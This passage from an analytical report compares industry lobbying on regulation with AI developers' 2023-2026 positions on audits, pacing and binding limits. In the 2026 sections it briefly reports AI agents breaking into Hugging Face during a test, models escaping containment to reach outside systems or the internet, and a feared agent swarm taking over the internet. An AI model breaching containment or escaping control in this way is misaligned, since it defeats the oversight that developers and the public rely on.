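Some of the support then faded. In September 2022, the EPA asked for comments on limiting emissions from new gas plants and existing gas and coal plants, according to InfluenceMap's *Utility Engagement on U.S. Power Plant Rules*. Dominion and National Grid had defended the Clean Power Plan, but Common Dreams (2024) lists them among the utilities that signed comments resisting the limits and arguing for a long-term role for gas. Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric, which usually supported federal climate rules, were absent.

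Dominion probably took both positions out of self-interest, since it gained from a rule that favored gas over coal and stood to lose from one that restricted gas. Vormedal and Meckling had predicted the same kind of reversal for oil companies and the carbon tax. Companies' investments under one rule can give them a reason to oppose the next. Opposition seems to have lasted longer than support, since InfluenceMap (2025) found that many of the utilities that fought the Clean Power Plan also strongly opposed the Biden administration's power plant standards.

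### Statistical evidence on companies' positions

Xcel Energy also signed the 2022 comments, and it too had once changed sides. In 2004 Colorado voters approved a renewable energy requirement that Xcel, the state's largest utility, had opposed. Xcel then found that the requirement hurt its competitors, who ran older, less efficient gas plants, more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

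Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, uses this example to introduce a model of two companies that sell the same product. A rule raises what each of them spends per unit, and each company then produces

output = (market size − 2 × own added cost + competitor's added cost) ÷ 3.

In the simplest version of the model, profit is the square of output. With a market size of 30 and no rule, each company makes 10 units and earns 100. If a rule adds 2 to the cleaner company's unit cost and 6 to the dirtier one's, the cleaner company's profit rises to about 114 and the other's falls to 44. If the rule adds 4 and 6 instead, the cleaner company's profit falls to 87, even though its costs still rise less than its competitor's. The cleaner company gains only when the rule adds more than twice as much to its competitor's unit cost as to its own.

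Kennard tested the idea on the 2009 climate bill, using data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. Missing data reduced the samples for the main tests to 2,722 and 531. A firm counted as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost a firm's competitors, Kennard measured how many of them were in places that relied on coal for electricity or had coal reserves.

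Firms whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. When competitors' costs were one standard deviation higher, the probability of support was higher by about 70 percent of the baseline share of supporters. A firm's own reliance on coal power made no clear difference. Kennard warns that these are only correlations, and a company's location is a crude guide to its costs. Still, they are better evidence that firms support regulation to raise rivals' costs than the carmakers' split in 2019 is.

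The model also implies that compensating opponents can backfire. Free permits make the dirtier company less hostile, but they also reduce the cleaner company's advantage and therefore its reason to lobby, which can weaken the rule. If politicians don't want to regulate, the cleaner company stops spending money on them. The utilities that challenged the Trump administration's rule did so in court, where they could win without the politicians' agreement.

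Kennard compares companies at a single point in time, as Meckling and Trachtman mostly do, so neither study can show that companies changed their positions after their assets changed. Showing such a change requires following the same companies for years. *Technological Change and the Politics of Decarbonization* (Vormedal, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question with data on individual power plants, grouped by owner. A related conference paper, Vormedal's *Market Feedback on The Politics of Decarbonization*, proposed to track Europe's 15 largest power producers from 2010 to 2020 and compare changes in their fleets of plants with what they told officials and interviewers. If companies became friendlier to regulation only after their fleets changed, that would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between clean and dirty firms.

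### The cases compared

| Case | Triggers, in the order they came | What companies did | Whether support lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and CFCs | Substitute, threat of American rules, treaty covering rivals | Backed a cap, then a phase-out | Yes, and it grew |
| Refrigeration equipment and HFCs | Substitute, then investment under a 2020 law | Backed the law and sued to keep its limits | Mostly, even under a government offering relief |
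| Cigarettes | Lawsuits, then the FDA's rule | Offered restraint in exchange for legal protection | No, once Congress offered less protection |
| Fuel economy | Threat of federal and state rules, then bailouts | Accepted strict standards | No, it changed with the government |
| Nuclear power | Accident, then stricter regulation | Set up inspections by peers | Yes, but without limits on the product |
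| Chemical weapons | Lost trust, companies leaving the business, trade limits | Backed a ban | Yes, at little cost |
| Coal utilities and the 2009 bill | Threat of EPA rules | Backed a cap with free permits | Not at American Electric Power |
| Utilities and the Clean Power Plan | State rules and cheaper gas, wind and solar, then a federal rule | A minority defended it | Past its repeal, but for some not once limits reached gas |
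| Guns | Lawsuits, school shooting, threat of a federal suit | One company signed | No, the deal was dead by 2001 |
| Methyl bromide | Treaty and threat of a domestic ban, with no substitute for producers | Fought it and won exemptions | It never began |

The order of events seems to matter. Threats and lawsuits quickly got companies to negotiate, but the companies withdrew if the pressure lifted before they had changed what they made or owned. The equipment makers and utilities that defended limits against a friendly government had changed their products or plants first, though doing so was not enough to keep the carmakers' support.

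Ten cases are too few to separate five explanations, particularly when several triggers usually arrived together. Most of the cases are American, and a country with weaker courts or less frequent changes of policy might produce a different pattern. European companies, for example, may be moving differently. e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds* describes an InfluenceMap analysis of 200 of the largest European companies, in which the share lobbying in line with global climate goals rose from 3 percent in 2019 to 23 percent in 2025, though the increase doesn't show why they changed.

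Historians also tend to write about industries that changed. If lawsuits threatened a hundred industries and ten gave way, a researcher who studied only those ten would find lawsuits behind every reversal and might conclude that lawsuits usually work. The gun and methyl bromide cases correct for this a little, but they are well known because those industries resisted dramatically. Most companies are probably more like the 120 utilities that stayed out of court.

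The entries in the last column also depend on the year one checks. In 2019 Dominion would have counted as a company whose support had outlasted the threat, but by 2022 it was objecting to the next set of limits.

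## What AI developers have opposed and accepted since 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has changed its position on regulation about as often as General Motors did on fuel economy, but over a much shorter period. It asked Congress for licensing in 2023, fought a California safety bill in 2024, emphasized growth in 2025 and asked for mandatory national rules in 2026. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has moved more steadily, from supporting disclosure laws to supporting a legal limit on the speed of AI development. Meta has opposed limits throughout.

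A developer that "supports regulation" may support only audits, in which outsiders check its models and practices. It may support pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, or restraint, which means a binding limit. Developers have agreed to audits much more readily than to binding limits.

### From licenses to disclosure

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable models. Licensing would have restrained developers, but no such bill was close to passing. The following week, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's draft AI Act, which was much closer to passing. He backed down two days later.

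In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to slow down. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down "made little sense back then". He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own.

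California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the first bill with a real limit. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

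OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor in August 2024 that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that would stop the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted several of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of it. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

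OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 did not contradict what Altman had told the Senate, since a company can consistently want federal rules and not state ones. But when a new administration asked for OpenAI's views, the company did not renew the request for licenses. Its March 2025 submission to the White House (Lehane, 2025) proposed voluntary cooperation with the government and included a quotation about sustaining "America's global dominance" on the first page. Axios (2025) reported that month that the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

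In 2025, California legislators passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not limit releases. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by meeting federal or European commitments. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025.

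OpenAI now lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, among the state measures it supports. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three. Anthropic's claim is stronger in California, where it backed SB 53 while the outcome was still open. The requirements the companies accepted in 2025 were disclosure requirements.

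AI companies, investors and executives have funded opposing political groups. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but OpenAI's support for the RAISE Act is less impressive because its president was helping to pay for a campaign against the bill's sponsor.

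### The first requests for binding rules in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety 17 months earlier, as PPC Land pointed out. In his June essay, Amodei welcomed the new order as an incremental step and asked for much more.

Amodei wanted to treat AI models like airplanes. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks:

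- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over the AI system;
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

The government could then block or reverse a release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic published a legislative proposal along these lines and promised it substantial financial backing.

This was restraint, similar to the limit in SB 1047 that Anthropic had supported only hesitantly. Amodei explains the change by saying that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, and that some of them have since become clear through Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security holes. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that Anthropic asked for binding limits only after it had become one of the leading companies.

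OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that month. It argued that the public should make the main decisions about frontier AI through democratic processes, and proposed evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and third-party audits. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said the blueprint presented a sequence of steps as "a list of obligations" and did not mention their prerequisites. A company can safely endorse an audit requirement that can't take effect until someone builds the system for carrying it out.

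On July 23, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance (2026), *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). These duties would make developers share information and allow outside checks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models and to have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

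OpenAI went further on September 9. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, also wanted governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. And he endorsed four California bills:

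| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Let the state designate independent organizations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Set registration and independence rules for AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and other protections for minors who use companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards |

None of the four bills limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop one, and the last mostly binds a different industry. OpenAI endorsed them after the main legislative fight, when all four had passed and needed only the governor's signature. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities.

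### September 12

Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", and Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

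Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination may be illegal. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

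Amodei said the slowdown did not mean halting training. He also did not want American companies to give up more time than their lead over Chinese companies. Within those limits, he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three competing developers agreed with Dario Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it was published. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work.

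They agreed on less than it seemed. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Hassabis had his own plan for a standards body, probably industry-funded, that would test models for national security risks. Musk doubted that officials could judge whether a model was safe to release and thought competitors should examine one another's models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies in control.

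Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused, writing that each developer already had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and could do so by itself. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, said, "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia's position is the easiest to explain, since slower development would probably mean fewer chip sales. Profit alone doesn't explain Meta's position as easily, because a company behind the leaders might have welcomed a rule that slowed them down, though not one that also kept it from catching up.

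### What Washington did with the requests

Companies asking for regulation usually face a government that wants to regulate them, but in this case the president was opposed. On September 14 Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. The Senate was a little more receptive. John Thune, the Republican leader, was discussing legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

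On September 15 Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments. This was a change from 2025, when OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation, but the company still did not back the whole bill.

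A more demanding audit bill in Massachusetts would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the companies disagreed about it. Lehane nevertheless listed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the things OpenAI had supported. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can favor audits but object to how often a particular bill requires them. BP likewise favored a carbon tax in general while fighting a particular one.

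On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. It does mention that it may eventually make sense to write these measures into law.

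Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Brockman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, all signed the accord. Zuckerberg and Huang could sign without changing their minds, because none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled.

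Anthropic's next attempt, a draft AI bill, leaked in October and drew a backlash that put the company on the defensive, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Anthropic kept asking for legislation. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also slow the general pace of progress and put a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which relays a Reuters report. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

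By December, then, the companies had taken these positions:

| Company | Outside audits | Slower development | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a law, and has let evaluators in | Proposed it | Wants the government able to block releases, and a legal speed limit |
| OpenAI | Backs a federal mandate | Agrees | Wants mandatory rules and shared standards for slowing or stopping, but has named no specific limit |
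| Google | Signed the accord; Hassabis wants a standards body to test models | Hassabis agrees with the direction | Has proposed none |
| xAI | Signed the accord; Musk wants competitors to test models | Musk agrees | Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Meta | Signed the accord | Refuses a coordinated slowdown | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Nvidia | Signed the accord | Refuses | Wants no new laws |

Only Anthropic had described a limit precisely enough for anyone to check whether a company was obeying it.

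### Words and acts

On the night of September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". The challenge is partly fair, because a company that thinks the pace is dangerous can slow its own work. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so it may sincerely want a rule for everyone and still not want to go first.

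OpenAI had already paused some of its work. In August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its safeguards during the halt. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

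These pauses delayed OpenAI's most important work, and no law required them. But both followed failures of its own containment, and a company might stop to fix a security problem whether or not it believed in pacing. During the second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and presented a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more independent.

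Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on October 15, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. Altman had called the idea great and said that OpenAI would do the same (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

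Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from what the evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and fits with pacing, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of what it concluded. The arrangement did let METR disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is more than the chemical industry's self-graded safety program offered in the 1990s.

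In November Anthropic announced two slowdowns of its own. It would delay pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

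The arithmetic supports some of this criticism. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, the voluntary 14-day wait would add up to 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which could provide something like the extra year or two that he says would make a large difference. Both totals are upper bounds, because the company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits.

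Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. The gap between the two waits fits a company that will accept a longer delay only if its competitors face it too. The voluntary wait doesn't restrict sales, so Anthropic can earn money from the model immediately. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

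The companies have not obviously slowed their releases. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and by then OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis wrote that Google's release pace was still accelerating.

Counting releases is a crude way to measure pacing. Some of these models were probably well into development before September 12, and several small releases may add up to less progress than one large one. But outsiders would find it almost impossible to check Altman's standard, that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone. Better evidence would come from inside the companies, and Anthropic redacted this kind of evidence from METR's report.

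### How the support holds up

The questions set out earlier for judging a company's support give different answers for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI on specific legislation. It endorsed SB 53 before the governor had decided, published a legislative proposal in June and has asked for a waiting period of a fixed length. OpenAI has supported "parts of" one federal bill and four state bills that had already passed. It deserves some credit for changing its mind about bills it had declined to endorse, but none of these bills would require it to delay a model.

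Anthropic also compares well on political donations. Its donations support the kind of laws it asks for, while those of OpenAI's president, Brockman, went to a group that opposed such laws. OpenAI could answer that it doesn't control how he spends his own money. In that case, his donations are weak evidence of what the company wants, and so is Altman's post on X.

Both companies have told investors something close to what they tell the public. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the draft prospectus for its own public offering. A prospectus is weak evidence, however, because companies list even remote dangers there to protect themselves from lawsuits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was also promoting a potential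 market of $30 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors when it put off its offering, so waiting did not mean going without money.

It is harder to judge how much this support set the companies back, and neither has published an estimate. A six-week delay could matter a great deal to Anthropic when competitors release models every few weeks, or very little if it had other work for its computers. OpenAI's pauses may have set it back just as much.

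The hardest question is whether the companies will still support restraint once the threat of stricter rules has passed. The White House was not threatening them with strict rules in September 2026, so they were not giving way to an administration as carmakers did in 2009. But Berkowitz thought that endorsing a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. An election was 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. Anthropic asked for more specific rules four weeks after the November vote, when we would expect the companies to have lost interest if political pressure before the election were the whole explanation. This counts against Sacks's suggestion that their support was an election-season performance.

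AI developers may also be endorsing rules they don't expect to pass, which is the explanation that fits ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax. This is less likely for Anthropic, because its voluntary delays mean it has already started to bear some of the burden. OpenAI's record is more worrying. It asked for licenses when Congress had no bill, and opposed SB 1047 when a limit on releases needed only the governor's signature to become law. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a law on speed might contain, so neither company had yet had to take a side on a speed limit that was about to pass.

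## Whether AI developers have a substitute to sell or an advantage to gain

Under a speed limit on AI development, developers could keep selling the models they already have, so they would avoid the loss DuPont faced when it agreed to give up CFCs. Those models bring in a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A developer therefore needs a substitute less than a company whose whole product becomes illegal. But its shareholders have paid largely for models that don't exist yet, and the limit would apply to those.

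### What a developer could sell

Selling existing models would be most profitable if a developer could also stop paying for new ones. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This presumably includes running models for customers, so only part of it went to training. Even a modest share would far exceed the cost of earlier models such as GPT-4, which Altman said in 2023 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train.

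Narrower systems are another possible substitute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. A developer could build many such programs for drug companies, engineers or weather forecasters, much as DuPont planned to replace a few cheap chemicals with several specialized ones. But DuPont's customers were about to lose the old product, while an AI developer's customers could keep using general models. Those models already do many specialized jobs tolerably well, so a narrow system would have to be much better to sell for a high price.

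Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed a safer design called Scientist AI with several colleagues in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show how uncertain the answers were. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world, which is meant to remove the main reason to fear losing control of it.

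Bengio's design only answers questions, which is a commercial weakness because developers increasingly sell agents that carry out work for the customer. A company that wants software written and tested would get less from a system that only answers questions about software. Bengio is developing the design at LawZero, a nonprofit, so the companies that a limit would restrain don't own it. Similarly, the makers of methyl bromide, who fought the ban on it, didn't own the alternatives.

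Scientist AI might be worth more to developers as an addition to their agents than as a replacement for them. Bengio suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A developer with a reliable guardrail could gain from a law that required one, as Honeywell and Chemours gained from limits on older refrigerants. No developer is known to have such an advantage yet, perhaps partly because no law requires a guardrail. DuPont stopped work on its CFC replacements when the threat of regulation faded, and we expect companies to underinvest in safer designs for the same reason.

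### What a common slowdown would save

DuPont could expect a cap on CFC production to raise the price of CFCs by making them scarce. A limit on new AI models would not have this effect, because developers could still run as many copies of existing ones as their computers allowed. If a shared slowdown raised profits, it would do so by cutting research costs and keeping deployed models from becoming outdated so quickly.

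The second benefit looks small so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4 percent of the quarter's revenue. A slowdown might not stop the price cuts. If the leaders paused while others caught up, customers would have several nearly identical models to choose from, and the companies would compete on price. CFCs were barely profitable by the 1980s because every producer sold the same chemicals.

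Research savings are also limited, at least for a few years, because Anthropic has already promised to buy the computers. Its commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, total $895.4 billion (ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, more than the $68 billion that four quarters like the last one would bring in. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) described an earlier total of $518 billion that Anthropic largely could not cancel.

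If Anthropic trained less, it could use more of its own computers to serve customers. It has been so short of computers that it rents some at high prices on short contracts, and it attributes most of its third-quarter operating loss to these rentals. A slowdown would let it rent fewer, which would save some money while demand for its current models was still growing. If demand leveled off, a slowdown would be much less attractive, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers.

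### A slower pace and a permanent ceiling

Investors have paid for growth that existing models probably can't deliver. Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)), or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion.

A delay and a ceiling would affect this value very differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to have a model worth 1,000 in three years, and that investors divide the value of future money by 1.1 for each year they have to wait for it.

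| Rule | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 751 | |
| One-year delay | 683 | 9 percent |
| Two-year delay | 621 | 17 percent |
| Permanent ceiling below that model | 0 | 100 percent |

If the developer also saved about 75 a year on research, a two-year delay would cost it nothing, but no realistic saving would make up for the ceiling. By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay would cost about 1 percent, which may be why Anthropic's shares could rise on the day it announced one. This also suggests that a company's support for pacing is poor evidence that it would accept a ceiling. Amodei asks for pacing but rejects a stop.

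The calculation assumes that the model is worth as much after the delay as before. But the leading company might be caught during the delay and have to share the 1,000. The result therefore depends on whether the rule also slows the companies behind it.

### Who gains from which rule

A company can gain from a rule that hurts its competitors more, but Salop and colleagues showed that this happens only if the company also recovers its own costs through higher prices or sales. No one has estimated this for AI, so the table below is a judgment about the likely direction. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying its developer.

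| Rule | Probable winners | Probable losers |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of developers above a revenue threshold | Auditors, small developers | Large developers, slightly |
| A license for each powerful model | Large developers with legal and safety staff | New developers |
| A wait before using a new frontier model for AI research | Developers just behind the leader | The leader |
| A cap on computing power used in training | Companies with more efficient methods | Chip makers, companies that have bought the most capacity |
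| A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models | Companies that sell access to theirs | Open-weight developers and their users |

Leading labs don't all have the same interests. Google earns most of its money from advertising and also sells computing to Anthropic, so it could withstand a slowdown more easily than a company that depends on its latest model. Anthropic would have more to lose from the waiting period it proposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, concludes that the company's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to competitors if it fails to do this. A company trying only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to slow down the process on which its own plans depend.

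Meta and the Chinese developers are mostly behind the leaders, so a rule that slowed only the most advanced models would help them, while a general freeze would hurt them by keeping them behind. Both also have a history of publishing model weights, which a licensing system might make difficult because a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. Chip makers have the simplest interest, since a computing cap would reduce their sales, though contracts like Anthropic's would protect their income for some time.

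### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say the leading companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people were using dubious studies to scare the public "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". Others suspect that the warnings are a sales technique. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing charge of "doom marketing", which means advertising a product by calling it dangerously good.

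The timing of Anthropic's statements has encouraged this suspicion. On June 4, 2026, the company published *When AI builds itself*, which argued that the world should have the option of slowing down. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, notes that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares only days before. The timing proves little either way, because talk of powerful AI may attract investors, but a promise to delay it would normally put them off.

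The developers reply that the rules they support fall on themselves. Amodei answered Sacks's accusation by saying that harming startups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had favored exempting small firms. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue rate, which leaves a new company plenty of room to grow before those duties apply. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it would focus on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced systems, Ripon Advance reported.

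The reply works well for audits and disclosure but less well for licensing, which OpenAI requested in 2023. A startup that wants to compete at the frontier eventually has to build a frontier model, so an exemption based on computing power would not help it, though one based on revenue would. LeCun's objection is also strongest for licensing, because a regulator could reasonably ban publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and companies that sell access would profit from the ban whether or not they had lobbied for it.

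### What the federal bills would pre-empt

Some developers want a national law partly because it could displace state laws. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to undergo outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

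The draft distinguishes between building a model and using it:

| | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| State laws on how companies train and build models | Suspended for three years |
| California's rule on publishing summaries of training data | Displaced |
| California's rules on marking AI-generated content | Partly displaced |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | "Federalized" |
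| State laws on the use of AI, privacy, civil rights, labor and copyright | Kept |

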